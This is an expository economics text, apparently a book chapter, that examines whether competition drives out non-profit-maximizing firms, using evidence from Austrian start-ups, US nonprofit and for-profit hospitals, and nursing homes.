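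The Austrian data give some evidence that some firms survived by changing. Among start-ups that lasted at least five years, those that began with the smallest share of women increased it the most. Weber and Zulehner think the owners learned what their prejudice was costing them. Chance probably accounts for part of the increase, because the average start-up had only 11 workers. A small firm that happened to hire nearly all men in its first year would move toward the average as it replaced staff, even if its owner was not prejudiced.

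Prejudice can also remain common while competition removes prejudiced firms. In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudiced owners keep opening firms as others close because new owners don't know how much their prejudice will cost them. Winter had noticed the same weakness in the selection argument. In Austria, the gap between men's and women's pay had stayed roughly the same for decades and was still about 22 percent for full-time workers in 2003–2005.

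## Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the same market

US hospitals are easier to study than prejudiced employers because each hospital's legal form is on record, while economists had to infer an employer's wishes from the payroll. Nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals have also competed for the same patients in the same cities for decades.

### Half a century of ownership

The United States had 5,121 community hospitals in the 2024 financial year, not counting federal and psychiatric hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026). Nonprofits ran 2,984 of them, for-profit companies 1,224, and state and local governments 913. The first two rows below come from *Does the profit motive make Jack nimble?* (Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues, 2006), which counted short-term hospitals outside Alaska and Hawaii, so the rows are only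 roughly comparable.

| Share of hospitals | Nonprofit | For-profit | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| 2000 | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| 2024 | 58% | 24% | 18% |

An earlier series, measured in beds, shows the same pattern. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003), in *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, put the nonprofit share of beds at 63 percent in 1971 and 64 percent in 1992. Over that period the for-profit share doubled from 6 to 12 percent and the public share fell from 31 to 24 percent, so for-profits grew mostly at the expense of public hospitals.

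Nonprofits kept a steady share even though they lost 21 percent of their beds between 1985 and 2000, while public hospitals lost 36 percent and for-profits added 5 percent. If competition steadily removed firms that don't maximize profit, nonprofits should have lost a good deal of ground to for-profits in fifty years, and it isn't obvious why they haven't.

### Which hospitals come and go

Chakravarty and colleagues followed hospital openings and exits from 1984 to 2000. They expected for-profits to leave first when demand fell, just as the mission clinic in the earlier example stays open at $18 after every profit maximizer has closed. They thought for-profits might also open first in growing places because nonprofits can't raise money by selling shares, even though nonprofits would accept a lower price.

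For-profit hospitals entered and left the industry at higher rates than nonprofits. For-profits opened 233 hospitals and nonprofits opened 139, although there were four times as many nonprofits at the start. By 2000, 28 percent of the for-profit hospitals of 1984 had left the industry, compared with 10 percent of the nonprofits and 11 percent of the public hospitals.

The researchers also compared counties that had both kinds of private hospital with counties that had only one. They sorted the counties by growth in the number of elderly people, who use hospitals most. The table shows the share of hospitals that left.

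| Growth in elderly population | For-profits, both kinds present | Nonprofits, both kinds present | For-profits, no nonprofits present | Nonprofits, no for-profits present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest quarter of counties | 48% | 18% | 28% | 20% |
| Second quarter | 38% | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Third quarter | 40% | 13% | 30% | 6% |
| Fastest quarter | 29% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

In markets with both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, for-profits were two to three times as likely as nonprofits to leave. For-profits with no nonprofit nearby left less often, which Chakravarty and colleagues take as a sign that when the two compete, for-profits are the ones that leave.

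The last two columns need some caution. Counties with for-profits but no nonprofits had only 1.2 for-profits each on average, so most of those hospitals had no private rival, while the mixed counties had nearly seven private hospitals each. Part of the gap may come from having any private rivals at all. The results on exits also changed when the researchers drew the boundaries of local markets differently.

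An exit does not always mean that the owner failed. In Texas and three neighbouring states, for-profits opened 110 hospitals and left 94. Across the country's nine census regions, openings and exits were strongly correlated for for-profits (0.9) but almost uncorrelated for nonprofits (0.08). The for-profit companies seem to have moved their money from shrinking districts to growing ones, often within the same region.

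### Capital that cannot leave

Between 1980 and 1999, the number of days patients spent in US hospitals fell by 45 percent, but the number of beds fell by only 25 percent. Hansmann and colleagues think nonprofits may largely explain the difference, because they can become what the researchers call capital traps. A nonprofit hospital has no owners who want their money back, so its managers can reinvest every surplus until the last dollar earns nothing, and can cover losses from reserves. The managers may believe this is their duty, and the doctors whose incomes depend on the hospital will encourage them. No outsider can buy a controlling stake and close a wing.

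A nonprofit hospital keeps its capital whether or not it earns a normal profit, which undercuts Enke's version of the selection argument, in which survivors must earn one. Suppose a hospital takes in $200 million a year and its buildings and equipment are worth $150 million. If it has shareholders who expect an 8 percent return, it must earn $12 million a year, or 6 percent of revenue. A nonprofit with the same buildings and equipment can spend that $12 million on free care or extra nurses, or waste it, and still operate indefinitely as long as it can replace what wears out.

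A nonprofit hospital's slowness to close can also be mistaken for efficiency. In a hypothetical town with one nonprofit and one for-profit hospital, falling demand leaves each losing $3 million a year. The for-profit's owners sell the site and invest the proceeds elsewhere. The nonprofit has $30 million in reserve, so it can cover its losses for ten years without changing anything. Long before then, it takes on its rival's patients and starts to break even. The nonprofit share of the town's hospitals rises from half to all, although the nonprofit may have been the worse run of the two.

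To test for trapped capital, Hansmann and colleagues compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area from 1985 to 1994 and estimated how much each kind of hospital cut its beds where the elderly population fell. A 10 percent fall was associated with a cut of about 1.5 percent at for-profits, 1.1 percent at public hospitals and religious nonprofits, and 0.4 percent at secular nonprofits. They had predicted this order because governments and churches have other uses for their money, while a secular nonprofit has no owner or parent organisation that would gain from a smaller hospital.

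The ranking of hospital types by how much they responded supports the theory better than the sizes of the responses do. Even for-profits barely cut beds when the local population shrank, and in the raw totals for-profits cut 21 percent of their beds over the nine years and secular nonprofits 20 percent. Hansmann and colleagues reply that nonprofits started out in areas with more surplus beds and so had more to cut. That is plausible, but the case for the theory then depends on their statistical adjustments.

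### Closed, converted or merged

The same researchers recorded what happened to 2,684 urban hospitals between 1985 and 1994, and their counts distinguish the hospitals that closed from those that changed.

| Fate by 1994 | For-profit | Secular nonprofit | Religious nonprofit | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 22% | 11% | 8% | 13% |
| Converted to another kind of owner | 7% | 6% | 15% | 14% |
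| Merged or split up | 10% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| Open under the same kind of owner | 60% | 73% | 68% | 70% |

Forty-five nonprofit hospitals became for-profits, and 27 for-profits became nonprofits. Because there were far more nonprofits to begin with, a for-profit was more than twice as likely to become a nonprofit (6 percent) as a nonprofit was to become a for-profit (2.4 percent). Hansmann and colleagues think falling profits probably led the for-profits to convert, which fits Lakdawalla and Philipson's model.

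Another 56 hospitals, an eighth of the religious ones, became secular but remained nonprofit. They may have lost part of their mission along with their religious affiliation.

Conversions later shifted toward for-profit ownership. A first wave of nonprofits became for-profit after Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, began paying hospitals a fixed price per case in 1983. The Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals* (2001) describes a second, sharp increase in conversions in the mid-1990s. Chakravarty and colleagues' counts imply that conversions added about 50 hospitals to the for-profit total between 1984 and 2000, and that the total would have shrunk without them.

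Public hospitals have been privatized far more often than they have closed. In the first version of *The Impact of Privatization*, from January 2023, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues counted 258 public hospitals that passed to private control between 2000 and 2018, nearly a quarter of those open in 1999, and only 41 that closed. For-profits took over 28 percent of the 258, and nonprofits took over the rest, about 186. In nearly 60 percent of the deals, the government kept the buildings and handed over only the management.

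### What happens after a conversion

Duggan and colleagues found that the 258 public hospitals had been losing 4 cents on each dollar of revenue before private operators took over.

Margins nearly always improve afterwards. What happens to patients seems to depend on who gives up the hospital and who takes it over.

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals were mostly small or medium-sized, more often in the South and less often teaching hospitals, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). Their margins rose, but their death rates and share of poor patients did not change relative to the others. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*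 (2014), that focusing on legal status was "a distraction". Studies of conversions in the 1990s had generally found higher margins along with higher mortality, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

Outcomes look worse for public hospitals that went private. Duggan and colleagues compared them with public hospitals that stayed public, which had followed similar paths until the takeovers. In the latest version of the paper, they report that private operators raised profits by cutting staff, raising prices and favouring more profitable patients and services. Mortality rose among patients over 65. They estimate that by the end of the period the 258 takeovers were causing about 920 extra deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 for each extra death.

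Poorer patients lost access as well. In the January 2023 version, which has more detailed figures, admissions of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by nearly 15 percent at the privatized hospitals, and total admissions fell by 8 percent. Neighbouring hospitals seem to have taken in most of the other patients, but Medicaid admissions across the local market still fell by about 4 percent. They fell by 12 percent where a few hospitals dominated the market and did not fall where patients had more hospitals to choose from, so competition seems in this case to have protected access for Medicaid patients, whom hospitals least wanted.

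Nonprofits took over most of these hospitals, so shareholders' demands can't explain the damage unless the for-profit minority accounts for all of it. The hospitals that Joynt and colleagues studied may have changed less after converting because they had been nonprofits, which already run more like businesses than public hospitals do.

Evidence from other rich countries is similar. *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (Goodair and Reeves, 2024) reviewed 13 studies that followed hospitals or regions before and after privatization. According to Medical Xpress (2024), quality generally got worse, and no study found clearly positive effects on patients' health. Hospitals that went from public to private also tended to make higher profits.

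Some worrying recent results concern private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually a lot of debt in order to sell them at a profit. Researchers used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 49 hospitals that such firms had bought with 293 similar hospitals. After a purchase, emergency departments had seven more deaths per 10,000 visits than those at the comparison hospitals, on a base of 52, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality*. Forty-nine hospitals is a small sample, but the estimate is based on more than a million emergency visits. The researchers suspect that staff cuts caused the increase. An earlier study linked such purchases to a 25 percent rise in preventable complications, such as infections, on hospital wards, according to Harvard Medical School.

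A buyer's mission can affect which services a hospital offers. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) compared hospitals bought by Catholic or other hospital groups with hospitals that had not been bought. Those that joined Catholic groups became 10 percentage points more likely to offer chaplaincy and 4 points more likely to offer charity care. Those that joined other groups became about 3 points less likely to have a maternity unit. Both kinds of buyer cut operating expenses and employment to a similar extent, so the Catholic groups kept some distinctive services but otherwise ran their hospitals much as other buyers did.

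### Why nonprofits have lasted

Current donations are the easiest explanation to rule out. Chakravarty and colleagues report that gifts to hospitals peaked at $2.1 billion in 1965 and had fallen by about 70 percent after inflation by 1981, but the nonprofit share of beds did not fall. However, past gifts and federal construction grants under the Hill-Burton Act helped pay for the buildings that nonprofits still occupy, and no investor expects a return on those buildings.

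The effect of tax exemption is harder to judge. The exemption saves a hospital property tax and lets it borrow at lower interest rates, because lenders pay no tax on the interest. In 1986 Congress reduced the borrowing advantage by removing a tax break for institutions that held tax-exempt bonds, but nonprofits still had 71 percent of short-term hospital beds in 2000, the same as in 1985. This is a weak test of the exemption's effect, since the rest of it stayed in place. Hansmann and colleagues argue that capital can stay trapped in nonprofit hospitals without any subsidy. They nonetheless suggest withdrawing the exemption from hospitals that provide little free care, to speed up their exit.

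For-profit hospitals also depend on public money. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* attributes their growth in several countries to what governments pay, and notes that they are generally no more efficient than other hospitals. In the US, Medicare and Medicaid covered about two thirds of hospital patients by 2019, according to Duggan and colleagues. The government sets the price for those patients, so a for-profit that finds a cheaper way to treat them can't attract more of them by cutting its price. This removes much of the pressure that the selection argument relies on and makes hospitals a poor guide to industries where sellers compete on price.

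Trapped capital and a sincere wish to treat more patients could both explain the pattern of exits, since either would keep a nonprofit open after a for-profit has gone. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that nonprofits may act as if their costs were lower simply because nobody disciplines their managers. Where demand fell, religious hospitals cut beds more readily than secular ones. This favours trapped capital, since we might expect religious hospitals to be the most reluctant to cut beds if devotion to a mission kept hospitals from shrinking. However, a church's mission is wider than its hospitals, and it may have had better uses for the money.

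The trap can't be the whole explanation, because it applies only to hospitals that are already nonprofits, and the sector has also gained new members. Between 1985 and 1994, urban nonprofits lost a net 18 hospitals to for-profits through conversion but gained a net 35 from governments. Nonprofits continued to take over public hospitals after 2000, but this can't go on forever, since only 913 public community hospitals are left.

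Patients may also prefer nonprofits because they trust them more. Records of openings and closures can't show whether this preference keeps nonprofits open, because a hospital that nobody has the power to close would also stay open.

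## Whether surviving nonprofits come to act like for-profits

Nonprofits have made up about the same share of US hospitals for decades, but some of them may now differ from for-profits in little more than legal form. If a nonprofit closes its psychiatric unit, recruits heart surgeons and saves its surplus, patients might not be able to tell it from a nearby for-profit hospital.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, offered an explanation for growing similarity that does not depend on profit. The two sociologists argued that the state and the professions had taken over from the market as the main force making organizations alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. It involves three kinds of pressure:

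- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others an organization depends on, such as lenders. About half of US states, for example, make an emergency department a condition of a hospital's licence or funding, according to Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*
- Imitative pressure is the copying of apparently successful rivals that Alchian also described.
- Professional pressure comes from shared training. Doctors and nurses at every kind of hospital went to the same schools, and they bring the same ideas about how to run a ward.

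These pressures can work without any hospital losing money or closing. They also need not push hospitals toward the most profitable way of operating, as competition would under the selection argument. For example, emergency departments often lose money, but for-profits in those states have to run them anyway, which makes the for-profits more like nonprofits.

Laws and training affect nonprofits wherever they are. But if nonprofits change because they compete with for-profits or copy them, the largest changes should occur near for-profits.

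### Hospitals of similar size

David (2005) reports in *The Convergence between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* that the average US nonprofit hospital had more than three times as many beds as the average for-profit in 1960, but only 32 percent more in 2000. His growth figures imply that the average for-profit became about 3.4 times as large over those forty years while the average nonprofit grew by about 43 percent, so the gap narrowed mostly because for-profits grew.

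But few individual hospitals changed much. David split the convergence between 1970 and 1998 into its sources. By the sum of his figures, closures of for-profits account for about half of it, and openings and changes of ownership for another third. Only about a sixth came from hospitals that stayed open under the same kind of owner. In the 1970s, small doctor-owned hospitals were disappearing and large ones owned by hospital companies were opening. By the 1990s, changes of ownership accounted for about 60 percent of the convergence. This looks more like selection among for-profits than a change in how nonprofits behave.

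David explains the pattern with a model in which all owners want the same thing. Nonprofits have lower costs because of tax breaks, but their owners can take the surplus only as perks. Suppose a hospital would make $12 million as a nonprofit and $8 million as a for-profit. An owner who values a dollar of perks at 80 cents values the nonprofit surplus at $9.6 million and chooses that form. One who values a dollar of perks at only 60 cents values the surplus at $7.2 million and chooses the for-profit form. When taxes or subsidies change, some owners switch.

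The model can explain why both forms exist without assuming that anyone is altruistic, and David finds that data for states and cities fit its predictions about size. But it assumes that all hospitals provide the same service, so it can't show whether nonprofits treat patients that for-profits avoid.

### A subsidy for treating poor patients

The economist Mark Duggan tested whether nonprofit hospitals act like for-profit ones by studying a change in California's hospital funding. In 1990 the state began to pay extra to hospitals where uninsured and Medicaid patients accounted for at least 25 percent of costs. Qualifying hospitals received an additional $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there the following year, but nothing more for uninsured patients. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by admitting a few more poor patients.

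Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. When a subsidy made Medicaid patients profitable, nonprofits and for-profits both sought them, and he found no significant difference between the two. Public hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from more than 42 percent before the subsidy to 29 percent five years later. Their share of uninsured patients, who were still unprofitable, rose from 38 to 48 percent.

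An equal response to a higher price does not prove that nonprofits and for-profits have the same aims. In the earlier example, the mission clinic and the profit-maximizing clinic both do one more check-up a day when the price rises from $20 to $22. How hospitals used their subsidies is a better test. For every $100 of subsidy, the net worth of nonprofits rose by $85 and that of for-profits by $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither kind spent significantly more on running the hospital, on buildings or on equipment. Both mostly added the money to their financial assets, and Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofits were no more altruistic than those running for-profits.

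That conclusion may be too strong. The figures cover only the first few years of the subsidy, and a nonprofit might save a windfall now to spend on patients later. The for-profits also kept the money when they could have paid it to their owners, which is odd for profit maximizers. Managers of both kinds of hospital may like having a reserve. Still, the program was meant to improve care for the poor, and the nonprofits did no more to improve it with the money than the for-profits did.

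### Which services each kind of hospital offers

Turning away a patient who can't pay can be difficult, and is sometimes illegal, but hospitals can choose not to offer the services such patients need. US law requires hospitals with emergency rooms to stabilize emergency patients before transferring them, but only as far as their staff and equipment allow. A hospital with no psychiatric staff can therefore send a psychiatric patient elsewhere at once.

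Horwitz sorted more than 30 hospital services by profitability and estimated how likely each kind of urban hospital was to offer them from 1988 to 2000, adjusting for size, teaching status, region and the local population.

| Chance that a hospital offers the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable), 1988–2000 average | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable), 1988–2000 average | 41% | 48% | 56% |
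| Home health care, 1988 | 18% | 41% | 38% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Nonprofit hospitals fell between for-profit and government hospitals in how likely they were to offer heart surgery and psychiatric emergency care, and the gaps stayed about the same for thirteen years. Home health care, which includes nursing visits after a hospital stay, is the most revealing case because its profitability changed. Medicare paid generously for it until Congress cut the payments in 1997. By 2000 the chance that a for-profit hospital offered it had fallen by 38 percentage points, compared with 8 points for nonprofits and 1.5 for government hospitals.

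The for-profit figures are less certain than the others because many for-profits did not answer the survey. In 2000, 26 percent of for-profits did not report whether they had emergency services, compared with 14 percent of nonprofits. But the missing answers would have to be very unusual to produce swings as large as those in home health care.

Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols repeated the comparison with surveys from 2014 to 2019 (Healthcare Economist, 2022). For-profits were still the least likely to offer unprofitable services and government hospitals the most likely, and the findings resembled those of a similar study from before the Affordable Care Act of 2010 (Medical Economics). But nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals were all more likely to offer a given profitable service than an unprofitable one (Fierce Healthcare, *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry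 unprofitable service lines*).

Duggan's results and Horwitz's are compatible. Nonprofits responded as strongly as for-profits to a subsidy for patients they were already equipped to treat. But they have been slower than for-profits to open services that pay well and to close those that stop paying.

### The effect of for-profit neighbours

Duggan's second paper on the California subsidy, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), found that nonprofits responded more strongly to it in areas with many for-profits. Differences in the nonprofits' finances did not explain this. The makeup of their boards also varied with the number of for-profits nearby, which Duggan takes as a sign that for-profit rivals make nonprofits more interested in profit.

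Billing shows a similar pattern. Medicare pays a fixed price for each case based on the diagnosis, so a hospital can earn more by upcoding, which means recording a more serious illness than the patient has. Horwitz reports that Silverman and Skinner found more upcoding at for-profits than at other hospitals, but that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded about as often as for-profits. In case studies, Horwitz and David Cutler also found nonprofits adopting the billing procedures of for-profits in the same market. Imitation is a natural explanation, because a billing method is easy to copy once a rival has shown that Medicare will pay.

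Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, looked for the same effect in the services hospitals offered from 1988 to 2005. They compared nonprofits in markets where for-profits had more than 15 percent of the business with nonprofits in markets where for-profits had less than 10 percent. Nonprofits with more for-profit competition were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 6 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care. In Horwitz's earlier study, the gap between nonprofits and for-profits was about 7 points for each service. Nonprofits with more for-profit competition therefore seem to lose most of their difference from for-profits, at least in these two services.

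When a nonprofit comes to act more like a for-profit, its managers may not have changed their aims. Suppose a nonprofit hospital makes $10 million a year on heart surgery and uses it to cover a $6 million loss on psychiatric emergencies and a $4 million loss on an HIV clinic. A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes enough heart patients to cut the $10 million to $6 million. The nonprofit now has to close the clinic or find another profitable service, even if its managers' aims are the same as before.

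Horwitz and Nichols favour an explanation of this kind, in which nonprofits try to provide as much care as they can while breaking even. The services nonprofits offered varied with the number of for-profits nearby, which should not happen if nonprofits are for-profits in disguise. They also offered less psychiatric care where for-profits neglected it, when they should have offered more if they wanted to fill gaps in local care. Their profit margins were about the same whether they had many for-profit neighbours or few, as we would expect if they spend whatever they make.

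Patients lose an HIV clinic whether its managers ran out of money or stopped caring, but the remedy depends on the reason. In the example, a $4 million grant would keep the clinic open. The California nonprofits that received a subsidy saved most of the money, which suggests that a lack of money is not always the problem.

For-profits may also choose places where profitable services are in demand anyway. Horwitz and Nichols adjusted for local income, age and education, and their results barely changed when they classified each market by its for-profit share in the first year. The evidence was weaker when they looked only at changes within each metropolitan area. They also cite a 1994 study by Norton and Staiger, which found that nonprofits and for-profits in the same location gave about the same amount of charity care, but for-profits tended to avoid places where many people needed it. So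 nonprofits differ partly in that they operate in poorer areas.

The influence of nearby for-profit hospitals seems to have lasted. From 2014 to 2019, nonprofit and government hospitals still favoured profitable services more where for-profits had a larger market share, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Whether nonprofits use market power

Competition with for-profits can weaken a nonprofit's commitment to its mission. Letting nonprofits merge might reduce that pressure, but Philipson and Posner (2006), in *Antitrust in the Not-For-Profit Sector*, argue that antitrust law should not treat nonprofits more leniently than for-profits, because altruistic owners also gain from market power.

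Suppose a clinic visit costs $40 to provide, and the number of visits people want is 100 minus the price in dollars. One kind of owner cares only about profit. Another, like the owner of the mission clinic, also values each visit at $20 for its own sake, and so acts as if a visit cost $20 instead of $40.

| | Price with many competing clinics | Price with a single clinic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
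| Owners who care only about profit | $40 | $70 | $30 |
| Owners who value each visit at $20 | $20 | $60 | $40 |

Patients pay less with altruistic owners whether or not the owners face competition, but they lose more when competition disappears. A single altruistic owner can charge a higher price and spend the extra money on other things she values, including her own consumption.

The example depends on donations, though, because competing altruists can charge $20 only if donors cover the other $20 of each visit's cost. Without donations, the competitive price can't fall below $40, and an altruistic monopolist raises it by $20, compared with $30 for a profit maximizer. Donations make up a tiny part of hospitals' revenue, so for hospitals, Philipson and Posner's claim that monopoly often does more harm when the monopolist is altruistic is less convincing than their basic point that a mission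 doesn't remove the incentive to raise prices.

Evidence from California suggests that nonprofit hospitals also use market power to raise prices. Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, estimated that nonprofit hospitals charged lower prices than for-profits but had higher markups over cost. In their simulation of the 1997 merger of two hospital chains, prices hardly changed in Los Angeles and San Diego, where patients had many alternatives, but rose by up to 58 percent in San Luis Obispo County, where the merger created a near monopoly. The increase would not have been much smaller if the chains had been nonprofits. In the published version, the maximum is 53 percent, according to a summary by the University of Bristol. Both figures are model predictions, not observed price increases. Philipson and Posner say that studies of whether nonprofits exploit market power less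 than for-profits have had mixed results.

Philipson and Posner count 37 federal hospital antitrust cases since 1980, of which 17 involved nonprofits. Nonprofits made up about 60 percent of hospitals. The count is weak evidence of how often each kind of hospital breaks the law, because federal agencies choose which cases to bring.

Collusion between nonprofits can help the people they serve. Philipson and Posner suggest that welfare organizations should be free to divide up territory so that together they reach as many poor people as possible. This works when each organization cares about the total amount of help, but not when each cares mainly about its own output, which is more likely at hospitals and universities because their donors give to one institution.

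Universities have colluded mostly to hold down their costs, even though many of them collect less in tuition than they spend and so hardly look like profit maximizers. The Ivy League colleges had an agreement not to offer merit scholarships, which lasted until an antitrust suit challenged it. Philipson and Posner say the aim was to offer more scholarships to minority students without spending more overall. They also say the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs college sports, operates much like a cartel that keeps down the cost of student athletes. A university with a sincere mission still gains from paying less, because it can spend the savings on that mission, but students who would have won merit scholarships or earned more as athletes lose that money.

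## Customer trust and the industries where nonprofits persist

Donations, tax breaks and trapped capital can each keep a nonprofit open. Customers can too, if they will pay more to a seller that cannot distribute its profit to owners. This nondistribution constraint would then raise the nonprofit's revenue, and it could survive competition without outside help. Economists have argued since the 1960s that this happens where buyers cannot check the quality of what they buy.

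### Contract failure

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a hospital's services are not very different from a hotel's. Yet for-profit hospitals had only about 3 percent of US hospital beds in 1958, while private nonprofits had 30 percent and governments had the rest. Arrow thought this might be because subsidies made nonprofits cheaper for patients. But he also suspected that patients, and the doctors who refer them, distrust people who sell medical care for profit.

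Customers can judge a bakery after a few loaves, but few people have the same serious illness often enough to learn which treatment works, and their doctor knows far more about it than they do. They therefore have to trust that the doctor is acting on their behalf. A doctor who seems to be maximizing his income undermines that trust, and Arrow wrote that "the very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations."

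In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann extended the idea beyond medicine with his theory of contract failure, which Malani and colleagues later compared with rival theories. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief. A donor who pays for food in a distant country never sees whether it arrives. The owner of a relief company could keep the money, but the law forbids a nonprofit's managers to do so, whether or not they are better people.

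### Why a selfish founder might choose to be a nonprofit

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns this into a model in which even a purely self-interested founder may give up the right to take out profit.

Suppose a founder opens a nursing home and promises each resident three hours of personal care a day. Families pay in advance, and no court can establish afterwards how much care a resident received. Giving t hours of care costs 16t² dollars, so two hours cost $64 and two and a half cost $100. For each hour he withholds, the founder loses reputation or self-respect worth $64 to him.

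If he owns the home, he cuts care to two hours, because any further cut would save less than $64 an hour. If the home is a nonprofit, he can spend the savings only on perks such as a better office. If a dollar of perks is worth 80 cents to him, he stops cutting care at two and a half hours. Families anticipate the cuts, so they subtract $80 for each hour they expect to be missing from the $250 a day they would pay for the full three hours.

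| Per resident per day | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Care the founder will actually give | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Price families will pay | $170 | $210 |
| Cost of the care | $64 | $100 |
| Surplus | $106 | $110 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $106 | $88 |
| Reputation or self-respect lost | $64 | $32 |
| What the founder is left with | $42 | $56 |

The founder does better with the nonprofit, which also has the larger surplus. If he reinvested that surplus, his home could outgrow the for-profit one, so in this case competition favours the firm that has committed not to distribute its profits.

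The result depends on how much families care about missing hours. If they subtracted only $40 for each one, the founder would end up with $82 from the for-profit home and $72 from the nonprofit. Higher profits also favor the for-profit form. If families would pay $350 for full care and still subtracted $80 for each missing hour, he would get $142 from the for-profit and $136 from the nonprofit, because the fifth of the surplus he loses by running a nonprofit would be larger. Nonprofit status also works as a promise only if it is hard to undo. Otherwise, the founder could collect the higher price, convert to a for-profit and keep the money. Glaeser and Shleifer rely on the legal limits on conversions to prevent this.

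Donors respond to the same incentives. If they give to the for-profit home, the owner keeps the money and still provides two hours of care. The founder of a nonprofit values each additional perk less, so extra money makes him less eager to skimp. This only works while he is short of perks, and Glaeser and Shleifer think it explains why some rich nonprofits try to stay short of cash, for instance by spending only 5 percent of their endowment a year. They consider reliance on donations probably the most important reason for choosing the nonprofit form.

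Private gifts covered 53.5 percent of US nonprofits' operating spending in 1964 and 23.6 percent in 1993, according to figures that Glaeser and Shleifer quote. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure applies only to organizations that serve donors, and that nonprofits built around paying customers solve a different problem. If so, contract failure explains little about the many nonprofits that live on fees, including some nursing homes.

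Glaeser and Shleifer argue that nonprofits should be common where sellers can easily cut quality after the sale, where the damage is serious and where buyers find it costly to switch. Patients can switch doctors or get a second opinion more easily than they can change hospitals, which may be why many hospitals are nonprofits and doctors' practices are not. Diamond sellers don't need to be nonprofits because a laboratory can grade the stones, although the Gemological Institute of America, which does much of this grading, is itself a nonprofit. Nonprofits should therefore become less common when quality becomes easier to check.

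### Nursing homes

Nursing homes fit the theory's conditions about as well as any industry. Most residents are frail, many arrive straight from hospital, and few people choose a home more than once. A relative who visits at weekends can see the rooms and taste the food but can't tell how often staff turned a bedridden resident during the week.

Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, studied 367 nursing homes in Minnesota, of which 219 were nonprofit, 99 for-profit and 49 run by local governments. State law requires all homes to charge the same price for residents with the same medical condition, so for-profits could not have made up for worse care with lower prices. Nonprofits did better than for-profits mainly on the kinds of quality that families can't observe, and about equally well on the kinds they can. This is the pattern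 contract failure would produce, though the researchers decided which kinds of quality counted as observable.

Chou (2002), in *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care*, distinguished residents with relatives who could monitor their care from residents without them. The quality gap between for-profit and nonprofit homes appeared where such monitoring was lacking. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, reports the same finding from earlier research, that for-profits tend to give worse care to residents who have dementia or no living relatives. This is better evidence for contract failure than an average difference in quality, which could arise because nonprofits have more money to spend.

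Nonprofit homes might also have better results because healthier people choose them. Families tend to pick a home nearby, so Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) compared patients who lived closer to a nonprofit home with those who lived closer to a for-profit one, assuming that distance is unrelated to health. Patients who entered nonprofit homes after a hospital stay were less likely to be back in hospital within 30 days, and their mobility, pain and ability to look after themselves improved more. Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2014) did the same for long-stay residents and again found that selection did not explain why nonprofits sent fewer of them to hospital. But they also found signs that nonprofits were slower to transfer sick residents, so fewer hospital stays may not mean that residents were healthier.

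A review of nursing home studies attributed about 7,000 of the 80,000 cases of bedsores in US homes to for-profit ownership, according to the trade publication Infection Control Today. The review also suggested that residents would get about 500,000 more hours of nursing a day if nonprofits replaced the for-profits. About a million people lived in for-profit homes, so that is roughly half an hour more a day for each of them.

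Some evidence counts against nonprofits. Melo (2023) used mobile phone location data to show that nonprofit nursing homes isolated their residents more strictly during COVID-19. They had fewer COVID deaths but more deaths overall, because more residents died from other causes. In his model, managers weigh profit against what their staff want, and nonprofit managers give up less by siding with the staff. The founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model could also spend his surplus on making life easier for himself and his employees, and residents gain from a nonprofit only if some of that surplus reaches them.

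### Who runs the homes

About two thirds of US nursing home residents live in for-profit homes, according to Infection Control Today. If families trusted nonprofits enough to pay for them, nonprofits should have most of that market. Eggleston (2024) finds in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government* that nonprofits dominate US hospitals and for-profits dominate nursing homes, although care is hard to check in both.

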